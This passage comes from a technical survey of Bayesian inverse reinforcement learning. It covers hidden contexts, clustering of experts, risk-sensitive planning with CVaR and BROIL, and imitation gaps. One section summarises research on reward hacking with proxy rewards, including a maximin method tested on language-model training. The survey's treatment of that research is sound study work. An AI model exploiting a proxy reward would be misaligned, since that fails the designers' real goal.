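where the product runs over the recorded steps. With a single known environment, the transition probabilities cancelled out of the posterior over rewards. Here they matter because they carry information about θ. If an expert at the fork takes a₁ and arrives in s₂, the roads must have swapped ends.

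The expert's actions are also evidence about the context, but how they change its probability depends on the weights. Suppose θ = 0 has a prior probability of 0.9 and the recording stops after the expert picks a₂ but before it arrives anywhere. Under the weights (1, 0), this choice lowers the probability of θ = 0 to 0.60, because an expert who wants s₁ would usually pick a₂ only if the roads had swapped. Under (0, 1), the same choice raises the probability to 0.98.

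The learner doesn't know θᵢ, so it averages over the possibilities when it updates the weights. Each demonstration contributes

β Σ p(θ|τᵢ,w) Σ [ψ(sₜ,aₜ,θ) − ψ̄(sₜ,θ)]

to the gradient of the log posterior. The outer sum runs over contexts and the inner sum over steps, and ψ̄ is again the model's average over actions. This is the gradient from logistic regression, calculated separately in each context and weighted by how probable that context is. The log-likelihood of a demonstration is now the logarithm of a sum over contexts, which need not be concave. The posterior can therefore have several peaks even when ψ is fixed.

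The program still alternates between updating ψ and updating w, but it must now estimate the context of each expert or simulated trajectory before using that trajectory.

### How averaging can hide a preference

Vuorio and colleagues use a four-state example to show why the learner should infer the context of each trajectory. An expert heading from s₀ to s₃ can go left through s₁ or right through s₂. s₂ always leads to s₃, but s₁ leads there only when the left-hand route is open. When that route is closed, s₁ leads back to s₀. The expert prefers s₁ to s₂, so it goes left when the left-hand route is open and right otherwise.

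Suppose the route is open in a fraction η of episodes. A simple learner might ignore the context and assign rewards in proportion to how often the experts visit each state:

r(s₁) = cη, r(s₂) = c(1 − η), r(s₃) = c

where c is a positive constant. If the route is open in 10 per cent of episodes, s₂ gets nine times the reward of s₁, which reverses the expert's preference. The order is wrong whenever η is below one half.

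A learner that infers the context can treat the two groups of episodes separately. When the route is open, both directions lead to s₃, so an expert who goes left must have r(s₁) > r(s₂). When it is closed, an expert who goes right must have

r(s₂) + γV(s₃) > r(s₁) + γV(s₀).

The two conditions together show that the expert prefers s₁ but will give it up to reach s₃. This conclusion does not depend on η, as long as the demonstrations include both contexts.

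Matching rewards to visit frequencies is a crude form of IRL, and a better method that ignores the context need not reverse the order. A Boltzmann learner with averaged dynamics would compare r(s₂) + γV(s₃) with

r(s₁) + γ[ηV(s₃) + (1 − η)V(s₀)].

The learner could attribute most experts' choice to go right to a high reward in s₂, or to the risk that s₁ leads back to the start. The choices at s₀ are consistent with either of the two rewards being higher.

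The matching experiment had a similar result. Its environment was slightly larger, with a reward of 2 in s₃, a reward of −1 in s₂, and two more states that led the expert back to s₀ for another lap. The context θ = 0, which closed the route through s₁, had a probability of 0.9. (The written counterexample labels the contexts in reverse.) The researchers learned rewards with and without inference over θ, trained a policy on each, and measured the true return over 100 steps, using eight random seeds.

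With inference over θ, the policy did as well as one trained on the true rewards, and the learned rewards put s₁, s₂ and s₃ in the correct order. Without this inference, the method ignored the context, and the policy earned less reward. The learned rewards for s₁ and s₂ were nearly equal, so the policy did not go through s₁ even when it could.

Vuorio and colleagues gave the program the true posterior over θ in all their experiments. The experiments therefore show that knowing the context helps, but they don't test whether a program can learn to infer it. They propose a variational autoencoder for that step, a neural network that would learn to estimate θ from the transitions in a trajectory.

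Such a network could fail on their own four-state example, because s₂ leads to s₃ in both contexts and a trajectory through s₂ contains no transition that reveals θ. Suppose the route through s₁ is open in 100 of 1,000 demonstrations, and the expert takes it every time. Those 100 trajectories clearly come from the open context. A network that uses only transitions would give each of the other 900 a 10 per cent chance of coming from the open context too, which adds up to 90. Experts with an open route would then appear to have chosen s₁ only 100 times out of 190, and the learner would infer almost no preference for it.

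Using the experts' actions as well as the transitions avoids this problem. If the weights favour s₁, an expert who went through s₂ probably found the route through s₁ closed. Weights that favour s₂ fit the data badly, because all 100 trips through s₁ would then be mistakes. Experts making such mistakes would usually have tried the route when it was closed, and the demonstrations would show them returning to s₀.

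### When experts want different things

If the learner can see the context that changes the reward, it can look for a rule that connects the two. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) represents the context as a list of facts θ, such as a patient's age and weight, and assumes that the reward weights are a linear function of it, w = Wᵀθ. The learner estimates the matrix W from demonstrations and can then calculate a reward for a patient unlike any in the data. In tests based on records of sepsis treatment, this approach generalised to new contexts, while behavioural cloning struggled.

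When nobody recorded the context, the learner could analyse each expert separately, but would need many demonstrations from each. Pooling the demonstrations would require fewer but would blend the experts' preferences. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011) proposes a hierarchical model between these extremes. Each demonstration has its own reward and β, both drawn from population-wide distributions. The learner infers these distributions together with the individual rewards.

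For example, suppose every expert at the fork has weights of either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the learner starts with a uniform prior on the share of experts who have (1, 0). If nine experts have shown beyond doubt that they prefer s₁, the learner gives the tenth a probability of 10/11, or 0.91, of having (1, 0). If the tenth expert picks a₂ once, with β = 0.2, this probability falls to 0.62. It would be 0.14 for a learner that started with even odds. After three choices of a₂ the probability is 0.04, so an expert's own behaviour soon outweighs what the learner expected from observing the others.

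Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf give two versions of the model. In the first, the experts follow the Boltzmann rule, and a Dirichlet prior makes the rewards of all states non-negative with a sum of 1. This fixes the scale of the rewards and so separates it from β. The second replaces the Boltzmann rule with a prior on how much value the expert loses compared with an optimal policy. The learner infers which policies the expert may be following, then favours rewards under which those policies lose little value. The researchers consider this prior easier to justify than the Boltzmann rule.

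The experiments tested the Boltzmann version on random decision problems, with one 50-step demonstration for each task. A sampler that assumed one shared reward found better policies than the demonstrators'. The hierarchical sampler's policies were clearly better still, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks, while the single-reward sampler slowly got worse. The simulated rewards came from a hierarchical model like the one the learner assumed, so the gain may be smaller for real populations.

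### Sorting experts into groups

Clustering methods assume that the experts fall into a few groups and that the members of each group share a reward. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues' 2011 method alternates between calculating the probability that each demonstration belongs to each group and refitting each group's reward, giving more weight to the demonstrations that are more likely to belong to it. The user has to choose the number of groups. Choi and Kim removed this requirement in 2012 by using a Dirichlet process, a prior that allows any number of groups, but they gave every expert the same β.

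A shared β can cause errors, because a careless expert may look like one with different goals. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) therefore sorts demonstrations by reward and randomness at the same time. With K rewards and H levels of β, each demonstration belongs to one of K × H combinations.

Telling these combinations apart takes several choices from each expert. Suppose many experts each make one choice at the fork, and half pick a₁. They may all be indifferent, or half may want s₁ and half s₂. If each expert chooses twice, indifferent experts will repeat their first choice 50 per cent of the time, but experts with weights of (1, 0) or (0, 1) and β = 0.2 will do so 76 per cent of the time.

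Zhu and colleagues prove that long enough trajectories determine the number of groups, their sizes, their rewards and their levels of β. They assume that the learner knows the dynamics, that every state can be reached from every other, and that no two rewards differ only by potential shaping or scale. With K rewards, H levels of β and n states, 2KHn − 1 steps per trajectory are enough, or 639 steps for two rewards and two levels of β on the 80-state grid in their simulations. With only 10 steps per trajectory, adding trajectories improved the estimated rewards but barely helped to classify individual experts.

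The researchers also analysed 140 yearly migration tracks from 79 white storks. A model with four rewards and three levels of β fitted best. Younger birds were more likely to belong to a group that migrated southwest, and older birds to one that tended to stay in the north.

### Inferring a new reward from one demonstration

Meta-learning uses many related tasks to prepare a program for new ones. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) applies it to experts who have different goals in the same environment. Its method, PEMIRL, trains an inference network q(θ|τ), which estimates the context θ from a demonstration τ, and a reward network r(s,a,θ). The training demonstrations have no task labels.

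Training could produce a reward network whose output doesn't depend on the context θ. To prevent this, the objective includes the average of ln q(θ|τ) over trajectories that the reward for θ would produce. This term is high only if different values of θ lead to recognisably different behaviour. For a new task, the program infers θ from one demonstration and inserts it into the reward network.

Yu and colleagues tested this by changing the environment after the demonstration. In one task, they moved a barrier in a maze to the other side. In the other, they disabled two legs of a simulated ant, as Fu and colleagues had done earlier.

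| Average return | Moved barrier | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.4 | 331 |
| New policy trained on PEMIRL's reward | −9.0 | 153 |
| PEMIRL's original policy | −28.9 | −47 |
| New policy trained on a reward learned without θ | −29.1 | −76 |

The method without θ learned an "average" reward across the tasks, which was of little use for any particular task. PEMIRL's reward transferred much better, though the ant still earned less than half of the expert's return. PEMIRL is only partly Bayesian, because its inference network gives a distribution over contexts but its reward network is a single estimate. It therefore does not measure uncertainty about the reward within each context.

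Later methods use the same structure more widely. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lets the starting states, dynamics and reward all vary with the context. *Multi-Mode Process Control Using Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the structure to industrial processes, treating each operating mode as a context.

In these studies the designers knew that the tasks differed. Real experts may behave differently from one another for reasons already in the data, in which case a hidden context adds nothing. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) examined this using 3,186 voyages by 202 ships in the Canadian Arctic. They compared a linear reward shared by all ships, a shared neural-network reward, and PEMIRL, which gives the neural network a hidden context for each ship.

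The shared neural network improved the likelihood of held-out voyages by 50.9 per cent over the linear reward, but adding PEMIRL's context then made the likelihood 16.5 per cent worse. Comparing PEMIRL with the linear reward alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that the context helped. Routes, sea ice and other recorded conditions explained most of the differences between ships. The neural-network rewards had a serious weakness: they generated routes 12 to 14 times too long, while the linear reward's routes were about three quarters of the correct length. The study tested only contexts that belong to a ship, so a hidden factor that changes between voyages, such as a deadline, could still matter.

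### A different context or a different reward?

Hidden dynamics can be hard to tell from hidden rewards, as the stork example shows. Zhu and colleagues assume that all the birds face the same environment, so their model attributes the difference between young and old birds to preferences. But they also cite the hypothesis that older birds stay because they can win the competition for local food. If so, all the birds may want the same thing, and the stronger ones get more food by staying.

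Recorded transitions can help identify the hidden context if the context affects them. Suppose an expert picks a₁ in 100 episodes that share one hidden version θ of the fork, and every recording stops before the expert arrives. The weights (1, 0) with θ = 0 and the weights (0, 1) with θ = 1 explain the choices equally well, so only the priors can favour one explanation. A single recorded arrival would reveal θ and rule out one of the two explanations.

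However, experts may not visit the places where the context visibly affects their trajectories. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (2026) gives the example of a hidden wind that pushes an agent towards one wall of a grid. An agent already moving along that wall does not drift, so its trajectory shows no sign of the wind.

If the learner can infer the context, variation in the dynamics helps, because each context is another environment in which to observe the same preferences. Rawat and Rust describe a proof that a learned reward transfers if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even when the demonstrations don't fully identify the reward.

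Some hidden variables affect what the expert knows or wants but can't be detected in the recorded transitions. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour, warns that a learned reward can then include the effects of the expert's beliefs and constraints. In the blood-pressure example, three explanations fit the data equally well: the doctors made mistakes, they disagreed about the treatments, or they saw something that is missing from the dataset.

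Benac and colleagues assume that the experts acted nearly optimally and measure how much information the learner would have to be missing. They fit one reward to all the trajectories, then hold it fixed and look for the smallest adjustment to each trajectory's reward that makes the expert's actions look optimal. In a navigation task where a hidden variable determined whether the expert should turn left or right, the shared reward predicted 68 per cent of the actions near the turning point, and the adjusted rewards predicted 99.6 per cent. Part of this gain is automatic, because the program fits each adjustment to the same actions that it then predicts.

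The size of the adjustments is more informative. The size was 1.2 in the task with one hidden variable and 2.7 in a task with two independent ones. In real records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, it was 13.7 when the learner saw only the time, 13.6 when it also saw variables that predict treatment poorly, and 5.6 when it saw everything in the record. Because the adjustments change the reward, they cannot show whether a doctor had extra information or different priorities. But if adding a suspected variable to the data makes the adjustments much smaller, that variable probably explains part of what had looked like error or disagreement.

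## When does uncertainty about the reward change the best policy?

A learner with a posterior over rewards can plan for the average reward, ignoring how widely the plausible rewards differ, or look for a policy that does tolerably well under all of them. If the goal is to maximize expected return and the learner will find out nothing more about the reward, planning for the average is enough.

### Why the spread drops out

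Ramachandran and Amir prove this from the fact that a fixed policy's values are linear in the rewards. The successor representation M of a policy π does not depend on the reward, so averaging the policy's value over the posterior affects only r:

E[V^π(s)] = Σ M(s,s′) E[r(s′)]

The right-hand side is the value of π under the posterior mean reward. The optimal policy for that mean reward therefore has the highest expected value from every state. Two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same optimal policy, even if one is much wider than the other.

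Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a shortcut across a lawn or by a safe route that barely touches the grass. The features are progress towards the goal and contact with grass. The robot knows that the weight on progress is 1, but it is unsure about the weight on grass, which is 0 with probability 0.9 (the owner doesn't mind) and −1 with probability 0.1 (the owner does). The discounted feature totals are (10, 20) for the shortcut and (7, 1) for the safe route. The shortcut therefore returns 10 if the owner doesn't mind and −10 otherwise, while the safe route returns 7 and 6. The posterior mean weights are (1, −0.1), which give expected returns of 8 for the shortcut and 6.9 for the safe route, so a robot that maximises expected return crosses the lawn.

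The optimal value V*, unlike the value of a fixed policy, is not linear in the reward. A robot that knew the owner's attitude could pick the right route each time and average 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 9.6, which is 1.6 more than it could without knowing. The theorem assumes that the robot cannot gain any of this 1.6, for instance by asking. It still holds for a learner that explores to identify a hidden context, if exploring reveals only the dynamics and the context is independent of the reward.

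The theorem is about the average over the posterior, so it doesn't guarantee a good result under the true reward. In Choi and Kim's five-state chain, the policy for the mean reward picked a wrong action even though the prior was centred on the true reward. This is consistent with the theorem, because that action would have been right under a different reward from the same posterior.

### Where the theorem claims too much

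Ramachandran and Amir express the result in terms of loss, which in each state is V*(s) − V^π(s), the value that the learner loses by not knowing the reward. They combine the losses of all states with a p-norm, which raises each loss to the power p, adds the results and takes the p-th root. Their theorem is that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected norm "for all p".

The proof supports this only for p = 1. The 1-norm is the sum of the losses, so its expectation is the sum of the expected losses, and the policy for the mean reward minimises each of those. The same argument works if we weight each state by how often episodes start there. For other norms, the expectation also depends on whether the losses in different states occur under the same reward.

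A small counterexample has two starting states, x and y, and two equally likely reward functions, A and B. Each action ends the episode with the return shown.

| | Under A | Under B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, action a₁ | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| x, action a₂ | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| y, action a₁ | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| y, action a₂ | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The policy for the mean reward takes a₁ in both states. It loses 10 in x if A is true and 10 in y if B is true, so the 2-norm of its losses is 10 either way. A policy that takes a₂ in y instead loses 10 in x and 12 in y if A is true, for a 2-norm of 15.6, and loses nothing if B is true. Its expected 2-norm is 7.8, so the policy for the mean reward does not minimize the expected 2-norm. However, the switch to a₂ raises the expected 1-norm from 10 to 11.

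The 2-norm favours the switch because it counts two losses that occur together as less than their sum. Few applications need to combine losses this way. A robot starts each episode in one state, so the natural measure is the expected loss over starting states, and the theorem is correct for that measure. Ramachandran and Amir also used the 1-norm in their experiments.

The spread of the posterior over rewards can change the best policy if the learner is risk-averse, is judged by its worst case, or can still learn more about the reward.

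### One vector, every return

To account for the spread, the learner has to evaluate a policy under each plausible reward. Let ψ be the policy's successor features, averaged over starting states and its first actions. One matrix multiplication then gives the policy's return, w·ψ, under every sampled w. Brown and Niekum evaluated their Atari policies this way.

If the posterior has mean m and covariance matrix Σ, the return has mean m·ψ and variance ψᵀΣψ. On the lawn, the weight on grass has a variance of 0.09, so the shortcut's return has a variance of 20² × 0.09 = 36 and a standard deviation of 6. The safe route's return has a standard deviation of 0.3.

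With a Gaussian posterior, the mean and variance determine the whole distribution of returns, and the average of the worst tenth lies 1.755 standard deviations below the mean. For the shortcut, this rule would give −2.5, but the true average is −10. A Gaussian approximation can therefore match the mean and variance exactly and still understate a rare, severe loss. This is a reason to be careful with the Laplace approximation and QVIRL.

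### Ways to measure a bad outcome

Value at risk (VaR), a measure from finance, is a quantile of the returns. The 10 per cent VaR is the highest return that the policy reaches or exceeds with at least 90 per cent probability. For the shortcut, the VaR is 10, because the bad case has only a 10 per cent probability. It would still be 10 if the owner's displeasure reduced the return by 1,000.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the returns in the worst tenth of cases, so it does register the size of a rare loss. A posterior sample is a list of separate values, and the boundary of the worst tenth can fall in the middle of a group of equal returns. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, therefore use a formula that works for any distribution:

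CVaR = max over c of { c − E[max(0, c − X)]/q }

where X is the return and q the fraction of worst cases. For the shortcut with q = 0.1, setting c = 10 gives 10 − (0.1 × 20)/0.1 = −10. Simply averaging every return at or below the VaR would give 8, since no return exceeds 10.

The maximin criterion selects the policy with the highest worst-case return, regardless of how probable each reward is. Minimax regret selects the policy with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the difference between the best return possible under a reward and the policy's return under that reward.

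| | Shortcut | Safe route | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 8 | 6.9 | Shortcut |
| 10% VaR | 10 | 7 | Shortcut |
| 10% CVaR | −10 | 6 | Safe route |
| Worst return | −10 | 6 | Safe route |
| Largest regret | 16 | 3 | Safe route |

The shortcut is also the best policy under CVaR if q, the fraction of worst cases that the learner averages over, exceeds 63 per cent. Randomising can also help under some criteria. A robot that crosses the lawn 16 per cent of the time has a largest regret of 2.5, compared with 3 for one that always takes the safe route, because it gives up a little less if the owner doesn't mind.

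Regret has an advantage over return when the rewards are inferred from demonstrations. Suppose both routes returned 20 more than before whenever the owner minds the grass. Potential shaping can produce this shift, so no demonstration could rule it out. The shortcut would then return 10 whether or not the owner minds, and the safe route would return 7 if the owner doesn't mind and 26 if the owner does. The 10 per cent CVaRs become 10 for the shortcut and 7 for the safe route, so a learner that is cautious about return now takes the shortcut, although the shift doesn't change which route the owner prefers in either case. The regrets are still 16 and 3, and the gap between the mean returns is still 1.1. The choice of a learner that is cautious about return therefore depends on what its prior assumes about the shift, which the expert's behaviour cannot reveal.

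### Bounds on the loss of a given policy

A hospital might want to know how badly a robot could be misjudging its task before letting it lift patients. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* estimates this using rewards sampled from the posterior. For each sampled reward, the method calculates how much return the policy loses compared with the optimal policy for that reward. It then takes a high percentile of these losses. Calculating the losses requires planning for every sampled reward, because ψ gives the return of the policy being tested but not the optimal return.

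A finite sample only estimates the percentile, so with 1,000 samples the method uses the 961st smallest loss, instead of the 950th, as an upper bound on the 95th percentile with 95 per cent confidence. The formula assumes the samples are independent, but successive MCMC samples are correlated, so the real confidence may be lower.

The researchers tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids, scaling the weights so that their absolute values summed to 1. With one demonstration, the bound averaged 0.94 and held in 98 per cent of trials. An earlier bound by Syed and Schapire, which relies on estimating the expert's average features, was 142.59 with the same data and would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. Much of the improvement comes from a weaker guarantee, since the new bound covers only 95 per cent of the posterior and assumes that the posterior is right, while the earlier one holds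 whatever the reward.

That assumption can fail. When the expert took a random action a fifth of the time, the bounds were accurate for β between 1 and 10. With β = 50, the learner treated the random actions as evidence of the expert's preferences, and the bound often fell below the true loss.

In a driving simulation, the researchers used the method to rank three policies given a single demonstration of safe driving. They compared the method with a worst-case bound, which assumes the reward under which each policy performs worst relative to the demonstration.

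| Policy | Collisions | Bound from the posterior | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives safely, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last. The safe driver keeps to the right, while the demonstrator changed lanes at random, so the two differ most in their choice of lane, and the bound assumes a reward that depends only on lane. The demonstration makes such a reward very unlikely, because it would not explain why the demonstrator avoided every car. A posterior takes that evidence into account, unlike a purely adversarial criterion.

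*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same bound to choose which questions to put to the expert.

### Optimising for the mean and the tail together

Once a learner can measure risk, it can choose a policy to reduce it. Finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large instance efficiently. CVaR is easier. Brown and colleagues combine it with the mean in a method called BROIL, which maximises

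λ × mean return + (1 − λ) × CVaR

Setting λ = 1 means planning for the posterior mean reward, and setting λ = 0 means considering only the tail. In the lawn example, with the tail defined as the worst tenth, the robot takes the shortcut only if λ is above 0.94.

BROIL finds the policy by linear programming. The unknowns are the numbers u(s,a), the expected discounted count of times the agent takes action a in state s. They must be non-negative and must respect the dynamics:

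Σ u(s,a) = p₀(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) u(s′,a′)

The left-hand sum runs over the actions in s, p₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the right-hand sum runs over all previous states and actions. The return under each sampled reward is the sum of u(s,a)r(s,a), which is linear in u. The CVaR formula adds only linear constraints. Dividing u(s,a) by the sum of u over all actions in s gives the policy. With the reward samples already drawn, a laptop solved a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes.

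In one test, a factory must decide when to replace the parts of ageing machines. Waiting is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, and increasingly so as a machine ages. With λ = 1, the policy never replaces anything. With λ = 0 and the worst 1 per cent as the tail, it always replaces parts in the oldest of the four age groups and sometimes in the next two oldest. Intermediate values of λ greatly improve returns in the tail and only slightly reduce expected return.

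A second test used a grid of white and red cells. The learner saw one demonstration, which kept to white cells and headed for the exit, and had to decide what to do in a corner that the demonstrator never visited. Planning for the mean reward led to a shortcut through red cells. When BROIL with λ = 0 measured return, it still crossed one red cell, because white cells might carry a penalty too and a long detour would cross many of them. When it measured return relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red cells altogether.

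That second version needs only the demonstrator's feature totals, which the learner can estimate from the recordings. Subtracting one policy's return from the other's also cancels any shift that adds the same amount to both, so it avoids the problem with potential shaping. Both versions of BROIL had better returns across the posterior than Syed and colleagues' maximin method and maximum entropy IRL. This was expected, because only BROIL optimises over that posterior.

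### Larger problems

Linear programming needs a finite list of states and known dynamics. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, adapted BROIL to continuous problems by reweighting the sampled rewards during training. After each batch of episodes, the algorithm scores the current policy under every sampled reward. Samples in the worst fraction q each get a weight of λ + (1 − λ)/q, and the others each get λ. With λ = 0.8 and q = 0.05, each sample in the worst 5% counts six times as much as each of the others.

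In one simulation, a robot could cross a grey region with an uncertain reward. The possible rewards included 50 with probability 0.4, 40 with probability 0.3, and −500 with probability 0.05, and the average was 5. With λ near 1, the robot drove straight through the region. At 0.45 it partly avoided the region, and at low values it went almost entirely around it. Training became unstable as λ approached 0, and the policy for λ = 0 had both a worse mean and a worse CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2. Giving the mean some weight may therefore help even when the goal is the best CVaR.

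Javed and colleagues then inferred rewards from ranked demonstrations. They used three comparisons to teach a robot to collect rubbish in a white area and stay out of the grey area around it. The robot collected 1.6 pieces per episode when trained on the posterior mean reward and 8.4 when trained with the robust objective. The mean reward gave about the same weight to being in the white area as to picking up rubbish, so the robot gained little by collecting any. Many of the sampled rewards gave the white area a negative weight, so a robot that only stayed there scored badly under them. In the video game Boxing, the robust agent landed 23.9 more punches than it took, while none of the five other methods exceeded 1.7.

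In a third task, the demonstrations never showed a robot arm entering a region that later lay between it and the target. The arm trained on the mean reward spent 13.5 steps per episode in that region, while the robust arm spent 1.7 and reached the target just as well. The results varied widely between episodes, and there were only three training runs.

These tests suit the method because each has few demonstrations and a feature that is easy to misread. For the rubbish and Boxing tasks, the paper reports the best value of λ (0.8 and 0.3, respectively), but a learner that can't see the true reward has no scores to use in choosing λ.

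### A test against a reference posterior

Bajgar and colleagues compared the two objectives on the 100 random gridworlds they used to test QVIRL. Each method produced one policy for its posterior mean reward and one that maximised the CVaR of the worst 10 per cent. They evaluated every policy under the true reward and under ValueWalk's posterior, which served as the reference. The ranges are standard errors.

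| Policy | True reward | Mean over posterior | Worst 10% of posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 ± 1.8 | 112.1 ± 2.8 | 59.9 ± 2.8 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 ± 1.3 | 107.7 ± 3.0 | 62.1 ± 2.3 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 ± 2.1 | 106.4 ± 3.2 | 49.0 ± 3.9 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 ± 1.9 | 89.6 ± 3.3 | 49.7 ± 2.8 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 ± 4.8 | 5.4 ± 2.7 | −86.3 ± 3.4 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 ± 1.1 | 27.1 ± 1.4 | 14.0 ± 1.3 |
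| Optimal for the true reward | 100 | 64.0 ± 3.4 | −4.1 ± 4.5 |

Optimising CVaR raised ValueWalk's worst-case score by 2.2 and QVIRL's by 0.7, both within the errors, but it lowered QVIRL's mean return by 16.8 points. All the policies ran on the same grids, so a grid-by-grid comparison might detect a smaller effect, but the paper doesn't report one. The gains were probably small partly because the prior gave every state an average reward of −1, so optimising the mean reward already somewhat discouraged visits to states that the expert never visited.

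Caution made a large difference only for AVRIL, whose posterior was poor. Optimising CVaR raised AVRIL's mean return from 5.4 to 27.1, although the paper says it lowered the mean return for all methods. The mean reward under AVRIL's posterior was so misleading that almost any hedge against it would have helped.

The bottom row shows that a cautious criterion can reject the best policy. The truly best policy scores −4.1 in the worst tenth of the posterior because it passes through states about which the demonstrations provide no information, so a learner choosing by CVaR would prefer any of the ValueWalk or QVIRL policies.

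### When the reward is only a proxy

A designer may have no demonstrations, only a hand-written proxy reward that roughly matches the real goal. For this case, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a maximin criterion instead of a posterior. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of c with the proxy over the states and actions visited by a reference policy that behaves acceptably. They then look for the policy that performs best in the worst case over all such rewards.

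If we scale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, the true reward is c times the proxy plus √(1 − c²) times an unknown part that is uncorrelated with it. An adversary chooses the unknown part. The worst it can do leaves a return of

c × E[proxy] − √(1 − c²) × √(χ² − E[proxy]²)

where E[proxy] is the new policy's average proxy reward and χ² measures how far its visits differ from those of the reference policy. Liu and colleagues prove that the new policy improves on the reference by at least this much if the assumption about the correlation holds.

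For example, suppose a one-step task has four outcomes, which the reference policy reaches equally often. The proxy reward is 1 for two of them and −1 for the others, and c is 0.8. A policy that always goes to the same good outcome earns the same proxy reward as one that splits its visits evenly between the two good outcomes. But the first policy has a χ² of 3 and a guaranteed return of 0.8 − 0.6 × √2, or about −0.05, because the proxy reward for that outcome might be too high. The second has a χ² of 1 and a guaranteed return of 0.8.

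The researchers compared their method with ORPO, which optimises the proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. Across five tasks, including traffic control and the training of a language model, the new method had better worst-case returns. Because it was trained to maximise worst-case return, a test with 1,000 randomly drawn true rewards is more informative. In that test, the maximin policy had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations in the traffic and pandemic simulations.

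A variant that assumes the reward is linear in known features was less conservative, but it lost its advantage when the true reward included features that were missing from training. The method also needs a value for c, and there was no principled way to set it. The researchers searched for the value that gave the best worst-case return, and the selected values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for a glucose-control task. The guarantee covers only states that the reference policy visits. In other states, the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be.

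### The case against caution

One objection is that a reward should already reflect how bad an outcome is. If −10 accurately measures how much the owner would dislike tracks on the lawn, the mean return already includes that dislike, and giving the bad case extra weight means passing up something the owner wants on average. Brown and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that considers only unlikely disasters and so never merges onto a busy motorway.

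This objection is strong when the learner knows how large the losses could be, but weaker when rewards are inferred from behaviour, because an expert who always avoids something reveals little about how bad it is. A prior with thin tails can then give too little probability to a very large penalty, which makes the mean reward too optimistic. Giving the tail more weight partly corrects for this, but a better prior would do so more directly.

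A cautious policy also depends heavily on the prior. After three choices of a₁ at the fork, the Laplace approximation gave w₁ a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.82. Suppose the learner is at the gate, where it can enter and take a₁, with successor features of (8.1, 0), or leave and receive nothing. The return from entering has a mean of 4.7 and a standard deviation of 6.6, and averages −6.9 over the worst tenth of the posterior. A learner that maximises expected return enters, and one that maximises CVaR leaves. But about three quarters of the variance comes from the sum w₁ + w₂, which choices at the fork give no information about, so the cautious learner leaves largely because of the prior its designer chose.

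Sampling makes the tail even less reliable. In the factory example, Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards and optimised for the worst 1 per cent, so only 20 samples determined each policy's tail. An optimiser can find a policy that happens to do well on those 20 but not on similar rewards.

No risk measure helps if the posterior excludes the true reward. Brown and colleagues say that BROIL "does not guarantee safety", since it protects only against the uncertainty that the learner represents. In the earlier example of the expert who liked the view from s₁, 1,000 episodes left the learner nearly certain that quiet had a weight of about 1, when the true weight was zero. The weight averages 0.91 over the worst tenth of that posterior, so a cautious learner would choose the quiet road almost as confidently as a risk-neutral one. If the model also allows each state its own unexplained reward,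 the average over the worst tenth is −1.1, and a cautious learner would no longer count on quiet having any value.

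## How should a learner act when it must find out the hidden context itself?

When the two versions of the fork are equally common and only the expert can see which one it is in, a learner that is certain of the weights (1, 0) still has to guess. Its return averages 4.5, while an expert who never errs gets 9. If the learner can take one step to read a signpost that identifies the version, reading it first gives a return of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so it should always read the signpost. The demonstrations never show this, because the experts already know which version they are in.

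Vuorio and colleagues give another example of such an imitation gap, a robot that learns from people how to pick fruit. A person reaches for a fruit that looks ripe and leaves it on the branch if it feels too hard. A robot without a sense of touch would do better to turn a fruit it is unsure about and inspect the other side, which people don't need to do. *Advances in Meta-Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Vuorio, 2024) describes a robot moving among steep ledges. An expert knows where the ledges are and avoids them, but a robot that doesn't know should move slowly and turn around when it detects one.

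### The tiger and the treasure

Kaelbling et al. (1998) describe a small problem that isolates the difficulty. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a treasure behind the other. Opening the treasure's door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and indicates the tiger's position correctly 85 per cent of the time.

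Vuorio and colleagues adapt this to demonstrations. The context θ is the door that hides the tiger, and each door is equally likely. Listening moves the agent to state T₁ or T₂, which records the latest report, and opening a door ends the episode. The expert knows θ, so it opens the safe door at once without listening. It therefore opens each door in half of the demonstrations. A learner that copies these demonstrations opens a door at random and earns (10 − 100)/2 = −45 on average.

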